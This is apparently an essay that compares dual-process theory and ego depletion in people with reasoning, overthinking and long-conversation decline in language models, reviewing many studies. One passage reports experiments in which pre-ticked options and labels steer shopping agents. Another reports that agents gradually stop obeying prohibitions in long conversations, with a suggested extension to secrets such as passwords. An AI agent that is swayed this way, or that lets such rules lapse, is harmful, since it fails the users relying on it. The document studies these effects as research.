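Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit. When the model writes that the ball is now under the second cup, a result from the top layer becomes an input to the bottom layer, and the model can use all 60 layers again for the next step. With L layers and T tokens written before the answer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from L to L × (T + 1), so writing 99 tokens gives a 60-layer network a chain of up to 6,000 layers. Each token passes on little information, at most about 17 bits if it is chosen from 100,000, but that is enough to record the ball's position.

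Small steps also appear more often in the model's training text. That text may never have included 4,817 × 36, but it included all the single-digit products that the written method uses.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, describe the process in similar terms. The software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) makes the same point about the hidden reasoning of commercial models, which is ordinary text that the model has learned to write on a scratchpad. Whether that text truthfully reports how the model reached its answer is a separate question. None of this requires two kinds of thinking, because the "slow" mode is the fast mode run many times, much as Sotala suggests for people.

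The same account predicts that long reasoning can do harm, because any mistake the model writes down becomes part of its input. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the model never catches an error, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37 percent of the time. Models do catch some errors, so the real figure depends on the model and the task. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work in which accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer, because errors build up at a rate that depends on how hard each step is. In that work, the best length was shorter for more capable models. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the decline to a limit on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Either explanation could be right, and neither depends on psychology.

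### Fewer intuitive errors

The best-known test of reasoning and intuitive errors is now mainly of historical interest, because the newest model it covered dates from 2023. Hagendorff and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the ChatGPT version of GPT-4, 150 newly written problems modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test. They also tested 500 people and excluded the 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. One problem asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles every day and took 60 days to fill it. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

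The smallest models mostly failed to parse the problems (GPT-1 answered "a lot"). Larger ones parsed them well enough to give the intuitive wrong answer, and did so more often than people.

| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
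| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Telling GPT-3 to use algebra made it write out its working every time, and its intuitive errors fell by 51 percentage points, as dual-process theory would predict. But correct answers rose by only 23 points. Other mistakes rose by 28 points, because the model often chose a bad method or carried out a good one badly.

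Most of ChatGPT-4's answers included some written working, but when the researchers forbade this, it still got 88 percent right, more than twice the human rate. The ban made no significant difference for ChatGPT-3.5. These results resemble Bago and De Neys's finding that most people who end up with the correct answer had it from the start. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that these models had developed good intuitions, perhaps because their training data contained many similar puzzles.

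To show that examples could have this effect, they gave GPT-3 solved problems before each new one. On problems like the bat colony, its accuracy rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven examples. On problems like the bat and ball, it rose from 0 to 78 percent after 30. But "intuition" may overstate what the model learned. The answer to every doubling problem in the set is one unit of time less than the total, so a model could learn to subtract one without learning anything about doubling.

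The researchers also used 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as how many animals Moses took on the Ark. GPT-3 answered 72 percent of these as if the assumption were true. When the researchers told it to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions, its correct answers rose from 18 to 54 percent. This is weaker evidence for the value of deliberation, because that instruction also warned the model that a question might contain a false assumption.

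None of these results could have shown that the models lacked a System 2, because of how the paper assigns the labels. It argues that LLMs have no machinery for deliberating internally, so any answer given without written working must come from a process like System 1. Kosinski told Stanford's business school magazine that the models "do not have internal reasoning loops" (Reese, 2023, *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*). By this definition, a model has a System 2 whenever it writes useful working. The experiments show that the working was useful, which the computational account also predicts.

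More recent models still gain from written reasoning on problems with parts that a single pass handles badly. Before its main experiment, *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on counting the letters in words. They got 80.3 percent right with reasoning switched off and 99.3 percent with high reasoning effort, and most of the gain came from made-up words. The paper takes this as confirmation that high effort resembles System 2, because Kahneman used letter counting as an example of System 2. But models struggle with this task because they don't receive words as separate letters, which is also why they used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". Spelling a word out gives them the letters, which a person can already see when reading it.

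Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) compared people and LLMs on a new word-analogy task. Interference from words with similar meanings made both perform worse, and it led people to reason step by step. Russin and colleagues still consider it unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps people and models for similar reasons.

### Tasks on which thinking does harm

Predicting that deliberation will hurt performance is more surprising than predicting that it will help, so finding the same harm in people and models should count for more than finding the same benefit. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, searched the psychology literature for tasks that people do worse when they think in words, then adapted six of them for models. They expected chain of thought to hurt a model's performance only if verbal thinking hurt people's performance and the limitation responsible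 also applied to models. They judged that three tasks met both conditions and three met only the first.

| Task | Why verbal thinking hurts people | Effect of chain of thought on models |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | Words describe the pattern badly | Worse: GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Picking out a face seen earlier | Words capture single features, not their arrangement | Worse: GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
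| Learning labels that break a simple rule | Explaining favours simple rules | Worse: GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds instead of 2.9 |
| Spotting a contradiction | Explaining how both statements could be true makes them seem compatible | Mixed: GPT-4o rose from about 53% to 94%, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73% to 68% |
| Judging when water in a tilted cup reaches the rim | Imagining the movement works better than words | No significant change |
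| Choosing the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | Mostly better: Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% on the easiest choices |

The labelling task shows most clearly what goes wrong. A model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. It saw the correct label after every guess and went through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the label 80 percent of the time, while each vehicle had a unique colour that identified it. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had the whole list right by the second or third round. When it reasoned first, it stayed at about eight out of ten, although all the correct answers were in its input. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning made it favour the 80 percent rule over the answers it could have looked up. People who have to explain the labels make the same mistake.

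The headline figure from the grammar task, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 57.7 percent, with GPT-4o answering directly. Reasoning was not the only difference between those models, so GPT-4o's own fall of 23.1 points with chain of thought is a cleaner comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly with chain of thought, from 65.9 to 67.7 percent. All of these models are from 2024, and the size of the drops may differ in today's models, but the experiments do show that chain of thought can make performance much worse.

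Liu and colleagues attribute the mismatch on the other three tasks to differences between people and models. In the original apartment study, people saw 48 statements for one second each and had to decide from memory. The models had all the statements in their input, so more thinking let them add up the advantages. This difference also matters for dual-process theory, because Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its reliance on a small working memory, and a model's input can hold a whole book. In the cup task, people do better by imagining the movement, and models probably have no sense of movement. In the contradiction task, most models did little better than chance when they answered directly, so reasoning could not lower their scores much.

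In the preprint, Liu and colleagues said that chain of thought preserved or improved performance on these three tasks. In the abstract of the published 2025 paper, they more cautiously described the effects as mixed, with some negative changes, which fits the figures better. They also acknowledge that the harm may have disappeared because they changed the tasks, rather than because models differ from minds.

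The human findings were a good guide to where chain of thought might fail. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought, and found that failures were significantly more common and larger in their own set. But someone relying on the human findings alone would have predicted harm on all six tasks, and it appeared consistently on only three. Accurate predictions also depended heavily on the second condition, that models share the limitation. This condition corresponds to t in the earlier formula, the probability that a human trait carries over, and Liu and colleagues had to estimate it from what they knew about models.

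Liu and colleagues note that only some studies find that looking for explicit rules hurts people's learning of artificial grammars. Even if that effect turned out not to be real, the most plausible explanation for GPT-4o's 23-point loss would still hold, because the difficulty of putting some patterns into words comes from language as much as from people.

Extending the human findings to further tasks is riskier. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposed that implicit bias tests might depend on the same kind of statistical learning as artificial grammars, so reasoning might change models' scores on them too. Reasoning did selectively lower the scores, but the experiments also found important limits to the theory that motivated them.

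### Too much thinking

Reasoning can also reduce performance on tasks that psychologists have not studied. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to misjudge how much effort a problem needs. On a trivial question, they may write tens or hundreds of times more text than a non-reasoning model for almost no gain. Some keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, or discard a correct answer given in the prompt. *The Deterministic Horizon* also mentions the opposite fault, dropping promising lines of thought too early. In one study of hard problems, wrong answers contained 418 percent more switches between ideas than right ones.

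These failures can look human. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions about common sense, found that extended thinking helped when the right answer depended on what a speaker meant, because the model could reconsider a literal reading. It hurt on some questions about physics and about which part of a sentence a word applies to, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. People can do this too, but accumulating errors would also lower accuracy, so the drop alone doesn't identify the cause.

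Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs show how hard the cause can be to identify. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* used HiToM, a set of stories with questions about the characters' beliefs. The hardest questions are about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3 percent at its highest. Changing the effort made almost no difference on two easier sets of questions. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM also clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. The researchers interpret this as a collapse of slow thinking.

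Some of R1's failures may be responses that were cut off before the model had answered. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters at roughly four characters per token. The cap can't explain everything in the paper, since limiting the reasoning of one small Qwen model and then making it answer raised its score from 48.1 to 70.6 percent. That experiment shows that the model could often have answered correctly much earlier, but not that the extra reasoning led it to wrong answers, because a response that never reaches an answer also scores zero.

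The question format also contributed. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, R1 and the small Qwen model improved markedly. Their reasoning suggests that with options available, they had been looking for the best fit instead of working out who believed what. Reasoning was also not uniformly worse on the hardest questions. Qwen3-32B can run with reasoning on or off. At the hardest level, both modes solved 58 questions, the reasoning mode alone solved another 49, and the direct mode alone solved another 39.

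### Two nudges that pull in different directions

The nudge experiment is a better test of dual-process theory, because the researchers used the theory to predict opposite effects in the same setting. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* sent 3,600 AI agents to a simulated online grocery shop, where each chose between two products in six categories. For some agents, one product was already selected. For others, a label said that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. In the theory, a preselected option is an automatic (Type 1) nudge, which works because people don't stop to think. Information about other customers is a reflective (Type 2) nudge, which works only if people take it in. More reasoning should therefore weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen the effect of the label.

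That is what happened, though the changes were small. Without a nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time, by design. With preselection, they chose it 92 percent of the time with reasoning off and 86 percent with it set to high. With the satisfaction label, the figures were 96 and 98 percent. Most of the drop under preselection came from the three larger models, and most of the rise under the label came from the three smaller ones.

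The theory predicted both directions correctly, so it succeeded as a source of hypotheses. But a simpler account makes the same predictions. A model that writes out reasons for its choice can cite "customers like this one best" as a reason, but not "the shop ticked this box." It's also doubtful that following the label is a mistake. If two brands of pasta look alike, buying the one that satisfied more customers is sensible, and a careful human shopper might do it too. The pre-ticked box is more worrying for anyone who hoped that reasoning would protect agents from manipulation, because high reasoning effort left about 86 percent of its effect in place.

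The comparison with people is also weaker than it might seem. The researchers acknowledge that some studies find that how much people think affects their response to nudges, while others find no effect.

### Looking for a second mechanism

A typical reasoning model uses the same network to think and to answer, so either training would have to create a System 2 inside that network or engineers would have to add one to it.

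In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a System 2 and measured whether it helped. One network writes the text. A second reads the first one's internal state and sends back 16 lists of numbers, which the first treats as extra input. The second network "thinks" without writing any words. For comparison, they gave a single network 16 extra trainable inputs and trained it on the same amount of text.

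The separation helped very little when the starting point was GPT-2. The best pair of networks averaged 48.5 percent on five benchmarks and the single network 48.1 percent, although the pair had about twice as many parameters. With a small Qwen-3 model, the best pair scored 49.4 percent and the single network 40.7 percent. The paper's abstract says that a single network nearly matches the best pair and doesn't mention this lead. One reason to discount the lead is that further training on this text had already lowered Qwen-3's scores, and the benchmarks mostly test common sense and general knowledge. On tests of mathematics and logic, the best pair was at most slightly ahead.

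The researchers also set number puzzles, such as combining 19, 36, 55 and 7 to make 65 (55 + 36 − 7 − 19). Every system got much worse as the puzzles got longer, and extra lists of numbers soon stopped helping. The lists also overlapped heavily in content, with little sign that they served different functions. Adding a training objective that made them specialise restored some signs of reasoning on the puzzles but weakened the model's general command of language. A separate reasoning module may still turn out to be a good design, but in these experiments it mostly added computation.

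In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for what ordinary reasoning training adds to a network. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained to reason. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each type, they found a pattern of internal activity that, when added to the base model, made it more likely to produce that type of sentence. They then had the base model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers identified the type of step the reasoning model was taking and added the matching pattern to the base model.

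If training had created a new ability, this should not have worked well, because the base model was still doing the writing. But for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering the base model closed, on average, 76 percent of the accuracy gap between it and the reasoning model. The largest of these base models rose from 69.5 to 95.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 97.2 percent for the reasoning model. The researchers steered only about 12 percent of its tokens. When they chose the type of step at random, the method closed no more than 28 percent of the gap. Steering with random patterns made the base models worse.

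Four other models had learned to reason by imitating the written solutions of a stronger model, and for them the method recovered only 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a network when to use steps it could already produce, while imitation teaches it new ones. They concede that their method may instead have failed to find the right patterns for the imitating models, and they tested only mathematics. An earlier abstract of *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* had suggested that the conclusion about reinforcement learning held for reasoning models in general.

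In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a pattern from a base model's activity. The pattern made the corresponding reasoning model go back and reconsider, but it didn't have this effect on the base model. Training had apparently connected an existing pattern to a new behaviour.

A dual-process theorist could reply that knowing when to check a result is the essence of reflection, so a network that learns this has acquired a System 2. That would be a reasonable use of the term, but it would make System 2 a skill learned by the same network that gives the quick answers, which is closer to the single-process view of people than to a theory of two systems.

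Training can also make a model's answers more intuitive or more careful. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, used GPT-4o to help write an intuitive answer and a careful one to each of 2,000 questions, then trained two small models to prefer one kind or the other. The models trained on careful answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic problems, and those trained on intuitive answers did better at common-sense questions. The two kinds of answer had almost the same average length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Training on mixtures of the two gave intermediate accuracy, which fits a continuum better than a switch between two systems. But the researchers varied the mixture gradually, so a gradual result is weak evidence about what is inside the network.

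### Automatic and controlled processing without any reasoning

Repetition priming is the effect of meeting a word on how one handles the same word later. Researchers can use it to look for two kinds of processing without asking a model to reason. In people, psychologists associate automatic processing with effects that withstand interruption, and controlled processing with effects that depend on context. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, asked 15 small models to classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with between 1 and 15 other words in between. Seven were base models, and the other eight had been further trained to follow instructions.

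Repetition made all the base models much more confident of the correct answer, however many words came in between. In most of the instruction-tuned models the benefit was smaller and faded as the gap grew, and in two of them it eventually turned into harm. Forty people did a shorter version with ten of the nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds by the fourth time they saw a word. Their benefit also faded with longer gaps, but it never turned into harm. In a second experiment, people and models filled in blanks in sentences. Again, the benefit depended on the gap for people and instruction-tuned models, but not for base models.

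Ren and Wang call the base models' processing automatic and the instruction-tuned models' processing controlled. Part of the automatic effect may be copying. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with dots but left the repeated words in place, the base models kept only about 15 percent of the benefit. Disabling the parts of the network that look up earlier occurrences of a word also sharply reduced priming in the base models, but not in the others. Only the general shapes of the human and model results can be compared, because people's response times and models' probabilities are different kinds of measurement.

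The experiment creates a problem for the usual way of applying dual-process theory to LLMs. None of these models wrote any reasoning before answering, so by Hagendorff and colleagues' definition, every answer came from something like System 1. Yet Ren and Wang found signs of controlled processing in half the models. "System 2" can therefore refer either to the steps a model writes down or to a sensitivity to context within a single pass, and a model can have that sensitivity without writing any steps.

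## Willpower in people and declining performance in models

Dual-process theorists describe deliberate thinking as effortful. According to ego depletion theory, one kind of effort, self-control, uses up a resource that the next task also needs. In people, this effect turned out to be much smaller, and to take much longer to appear, than psychologists first reported. AI agents also often do worse the longer they work, but for reasons other than depletion, and rest would not restore their performance.

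### From radishes to blood sugar

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and three colleagues published the experiment that made ego depletion famous. They asked 67 students to skip a meal and brought them into a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate biscuits. Some could eat the biscuits, while others had to leave them alone and eat radishes. Both groups then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, not knowing that the figures were impossible. The radish eaters gave up after 8.4 minutes on average and the biscuit eaters after 18.9. A third group, which had seen no food, lasted 20.9 minutes. The difference between the first two groups was far above a Cohen's d of 0.8, which psychologists call a large effect.

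Baumeister concluded that resisting the biscuits had used up energy that the students needed for the puzzle. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) explain that the name "ego depletion" pays homage to Freud, who had proposed that energy makes up part of the self. The theory was unusually broad. It held that people draw on a single store of energy to resist food, control their emotions, concentrate and make difficult choices, so an experimenter could pair almost any two demanding tasks and call the result a test of the theory. Psychologists went on to run more than 1,000 such studies.

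For a while, the store of willpower seemed to be glucose. *Self-control relies on glucose as a limited energy source* (2007) reported that acts of self-control lowered people's blood sugar, and that people with low blood sugar after one task did worse on the next. Robert Kurzban, a psychologist then at the University of Pennsylvania, reanalysed the data and concluded that they showed no extra use of glucose, according to Medical Xpress' *Contrary to Popular Models, Sugar Is Not Burned by Self-Control Tasks* (2010). The idea was also implausible because the brain's total energy use hardly rises when a person concentrates.

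Sugary drinks seemed to help tired people in some experiments, but the results didn't fit the idea that sugar fuels willpower. Some experimenters reported a benefit even when people only rinsed their mouths with the drink and spat it out. Jarrett (2012), in *Labs worldwide report converging evidence that undermines the low-sugar theory*, took the new results to mean that willpower depends on motivation and on how the body allocates glucose, not on a shortage of it. Job et al. (2013), in *Beliefs about willpower determine the impact of glucose on self-control*, found that sugar helped only people who believed that willpower runs out. Those who thought it plentiful did well with or without sugar, whereas a shortage of fuel should affect both groups alike.

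Baumeister and other defenders of the theory changed it in response to results like these. In the version that Baumeister and Vohs defend, the brain reduces effort well before it runs out of energy, because it is using energy at a rate it can't sustain. It may keep up the effort anyway if the task is important or more energy is on the way. This is more plausible than the idea that people do worse because their energy has run out, but it is also harder to refute, since it can explain a drop in performance on the second task as conserving energy and the lack of a drop by the task's importance to the person.

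### Four tests in many laboratories

*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), led by the psychologist Martin Hagger, was the first large test. Twenty-three laboratories ran the same pair of computer tasks with 2,141 people. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so the data were compatible with no effect or a small one, but hardly with a larger one. Discover Magazine reported that two laboratories found a significant effect and a third found one in the opposite direction. If the effect didn't exist, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests.

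Another team, led by Junhua Dang, used different tasks and found slightly stronger evidence of ego depletion. In *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), 12 laboratories tested 1,775 people and found a statistically significant effect of 0.10, which rose to 0.16 when the team excluded people who might have been answering at random.

Kathleen Vohs, Baumeister's co-author on the revised theory, led the largest test. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), 36 laboratories each chose one of two procedures and tested 3,531 people in all. The planned analysis gave an effect of 0.06, which was not significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of around 0.3. When the researchers included the people their rules had excluded, the effect was 0.08 and significant. The effect also seemed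 larger in people who said they felt more tired. People's beliefs about willpower made no difference, which doesn't support Job's explanation.

Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) then clearly replicated the effect in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. They suspected that earlier tests had failed because the first task was too easy, so they had people spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding antisaccade task, in which a flash appears on one side of a screen and the person has to look the other way. The second task was a go/no-go task, in which people respond quickly to most signals but hold back on a few. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and barely varied between samples.

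With an effect size of 0.33, a random person from the rested group would outperform a random person from the tired group about 59 percent of the time. That difference is real but modest after half an hour of hard work, and much smaller than the gap between the radish eaters and the biscuit eaters.

### A triumph or a change of subject

Baumeister's *The Triumph of Ego Depletion* says the 2025 result should settle the case, and calls ego depletion possibly the best replicated finding in social psychology. It argues that earlier replications failed because their short, computer-run tasks didn't deplete people, and so never tested what depletion does. Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data gives this some support, because it found the predicted result among the few participants who did become depleted.

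That defence works only if researchers can tell who is depleted before looking at how they perform. Researchers usually ask people how tired they feel, but people who report more fatigue may just be bored by the experiment and do worse on the second task for that reason. The reanalysis therefore can't establish that depletion caused the worse performance.

Baumeister also points to hundreds of significant findings in favour and almost none against. If these were all luck, he argues, just as many experiments should have found that people do better after using self-control. But researchers looking for depletion have little reason to write up an experiment that found the opposite. Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* analysed 1,818 test results from 166 articles. Sixty-nine percent were significant, but the strength of those significant results implied that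 only about 13 percent of all the tests run should have been significant. This points to heavy selective reporting, but it doesn't prove that every finding is false. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on ego depletion and now rejects the original theory, has conceded in a discussion with readers that explaining away the whole literature would require an implausible number of unpublished failed studies.

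Baumeister generously counts two complete successes and two partial ones among the large tests. The first complete success appears to be the 12-laboratory study, which found an effect of 0.10. One of the partial successes appears to be Vohs's study, and Baumeister complains that an editor had its positive analysis buried in a supplementary file. The published abstract reports that analysis and labels it exploratory because the researchers had not planned to rely on it. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review from the same side of the debate, described the effect's replicability as well established before the 2025 study appeared.

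Inzlicht, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, finds Dang and colleagues' new result about as convincing as results in psychology get, but disagrees with them about what they found. The original theory described a special resource that a few minutes of self-control could drain, and some of its advocates insisted that this was not ordinary fatigue. Researchers have known for a century that people tire after long mental work. If depletion takes 30 to 40 minutes of exhausting effort to produce, Inzlicht sees little to distinguish it from fatigue.

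On this reading, the new study can't validate the old ones, because nearly all of them used tasks that lasted only a few minutes. Their conclusions about impulse buying, prejudice and other topics would need new experiments with about 320 people each. Some researchers still use short tasks. *Ego depletion and its role regarding the attitudes and behavior*, a study of sustainable food choices, had people copy out a text for six minutes while leaving out the letters "e" and "n", and described this as a task that effectively exhausts self-control.

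Baumeister and Inzlicht cite the same evidence from outside the laboratory. Doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day, and hospital staff wash their hands less towards the end of a long shift. Baumeister interprets this as depletion and Inzlicht as fatigue. We can't tell from this evidence which of them is right, and the pattern may partly reflect something else, such as a growing queue of patients.

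An experiment could decide whether self-control draws on a special resource. One group would spend 40 minutes on a task that demands self-control, and another would spend 40 minutes on an equally tiring task that doesn't. If only the first group did worse afterwards, that would support a special resource, but if both did, ordinary fatigue would be enough to explain the result. Inzlicht has the stronger argument for now, because the old claim was about brief acts of self-control, and the large tests of brief acts found almost no effect.

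### Unable or unwilling

Fatigue can also occur without anything running out. According to Inzlicht, the leading theories of fatigue are about motivation and hold that tired people become less willing to make an effort, not less able. A student who has eaten radishes as instructed may feel that they have done enough for the experimenter and want to stop. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* is consistent with this view, because a person who responds more strongly to rewards after exerting self-control has shifted priorities, whether or not their reserves have fallen.

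Kurzban and three colleagues proposed a more exact version in 2013, based on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative a person gives up. People can concentrate on only one or two things at a time, so working on a dull puzzle keeps them from doing something else. On this account, the feeling of effort signals the opportunity cost. For example, someone might value working on the puzzle at 5 and looking at their phone at 3, so they keep working. After 20 minutes without progress, they value the puzzle at only 2 and give up. They have not used up a mental resource, and an offer of money would bring them straight back to the puzzle.

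Baumeister reports that depleted people perform well if they get a good enough incentive, such as money, which is why the theory now says that people conserve willpower rather than exhaust it. He says this extra effort leaves them even more depleted afterwards. Under the opportunity-cost account, by contrast, they have nothing to recover from and should do worse later only if the next task isn't worth their while. Measuring performance on that next task would test the two accounts better than showing again that people's performance declines.

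### An index of fatigue for models

Engineers have noticed that language models can also get worse as they write for a long time, repeating themselves or losing track of their instructions. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) call this "cognitive fatigue" and propose a Fatigue Index to detect it while the model is writing. The index combines three measurements taken at every token.

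One is attention to the prompt. To produce each token, a transformer gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The index uses A, the share of that weight in the network's last layer that falls on the opening part of the prompt. Another is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Very low entropy means that the model is almost certain what comes next, as it is in the middle of a repetitive loop, and very high entropy means that nearly anything could follow. The last is drift, the distance between the network's internal state now and its state at the end of the prompt. The formula is

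FI = 0.40(1 − A) + 0.35E + 0.25D

where E is a penalty from 0 to 1 for entropy outside a "healthy" band of 3.8 to 5.0, and D is the drift as a fraction of a fixed maximum. Suppose a tenth of the attention is on the prompt, the entropy is 1.9 (half the lower limit, so E = 0.5) and the drift is half the maximum. The index is then 0.36 + 0.175 + 0.125 = 0.66. Marwah and colleagues suggest raising an alert at 0.50.

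They tested the index mainly on OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, using 27,405 answers to questions from three standard question sets. The index's correlation with repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86 when they used whole answers, but only about 0.4 when they used the first 20 tokens, so it is much better at recognising a loop than at predicting one. On one question set, a random answer from the most repetitive quarter had a higher index than a random answer from the rest about 98 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for entropy alone.

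The attention measurement did worse than chance, at 31 percent, meaning that answers with less attention to the prompt tended to be less repetitive. Marwah and colleagues still give attention the largest weight in the formula because they expect it to reflect how well a model follows instructions, but they didn't test this.

The pattern over time is even less like tiredness. No answer was longer than 120 tokens, about a short paragraph, and the index rose sharply within the first five. Some of that rise would happen even if nothing had gone wrong, because attention always adds up to 1 and each new token takes a share, so the share left for the prompt tends to shrink as the text gets longer. When the researchers padded the input to 1,446 tokens, attention to the prompt was close to zero from the beginning, which means a model can count as exhausted on this measure before it has written anything.

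The index is still useful for detecting repetitive text with little computation. Marwah and colleagues are candid about its limits, describing it as a detector of degeneration in long text and saying that it doesn't cover factual errors. They use psychology only for vocabulary, and call the word "fatigue" a deliberate analogy that implies nothing about cognition or experience.

### Prohibitions that fade

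Agents have longer conversations than this. The more serious worry is that they stop following their rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested 12 models in a simulated investigation of why a web application had failed. Early in the conversation, the model read a file with eight formatting rules for its answers. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Gamage ran each combination of model, conversation length and condition about 30 times.

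The headline result comes from Mistral Large 3. At turn 5 it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of its reports. By turn 16 this had fallen to 33 percent, and by turn 25 to 20 percent. It included the incident number every time. The other results are less tidy. These are the percentages of reports that obeyed some of the rules in an ordinary conversation, without extra material:

| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
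|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Never write "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60 | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | End with a set phrase | 47 | 40 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77 | 60 | 63 |
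| Nemotron 120B | Include the incident number | 37 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models kept following most of the prohibitions, and Qwen broke one requirement more often than not at every conversation length. Nemotron got better at including the incident number as the conversation went on, which no theory of fatigue would predict. Gemma barely broke any rules. Gamage has detailed results for only these four models, so the paper's title is too broad. The experiment does establish that some models gradually stop obeying some prohibitions, even though nobody is trying to make them.

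Gamage thinks the main cause is dilution, meaning that the rules get less attention as other text accumulates. Models write bullet points by habit, and a rule near the start of a long conversation may have too little influence to override the habit. A second explanation is copying. Every response that contains the incident number is an example for the next one, but a response without bullet points gives the model nothing to copy, and a single slip leaves bullet points in the conversation for later responses to copy. Gamage accepts that the experiment can't fully separate the two. Both explanations concern the text in the model's input.

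All eight rules were about formatting. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as a ban on bullet points, and calls testing this the obvious next step. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because developers train models to protect secrets but not to avoid bullet points.

A version of the marshmallow test comes closer to testing willpower. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran 19,200 agents, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each step, the agent received a message that another minute had passed, and it could eat a marshmallow for one point or keep waiting for two points at the end. At the first step, 12.5 percent of agents ate the marshmallow. Another 11.6 percent ate it across all later steps, an average of less than 1 percent per step. If resisting used up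 willpower, agents should have given in more often as time went on.

This is weaker evidence against a store of willpower than it looks. Manakina and colleagues told some agents to act as children or as people who crave sweets, and these agents gave in far more readily. Once they had eaten and dropped out, the agents still waiting were the more patient ones, which would lower the rate of giving in even if each agent's resolve were slowly weakening. But the design doesn't support a store either, and when the researchers stopped assigning ages and cravings, nearly every agent waited to the end.

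### What runs out, and what a rest would do

The comparison with tired people fails because we can't identify anything the model has used up. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, don't normally change while it is in use, and the thousandth token goes through the same layers as the first. A model can reach its maximum input length, but Gamage's conversations peaked at about 35,000 tokens in models that can take at least 128,000, and the rules were still in the input when the models broke them.

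A rest would not help the model either. If a user leaves a conversation at midnight and returns to it at eight the next morning, the network receives the same input and computes the same probabilities, apart from small numerical differences. A person who had been debugging a web application until midnight would probably do better after a night's sleep.

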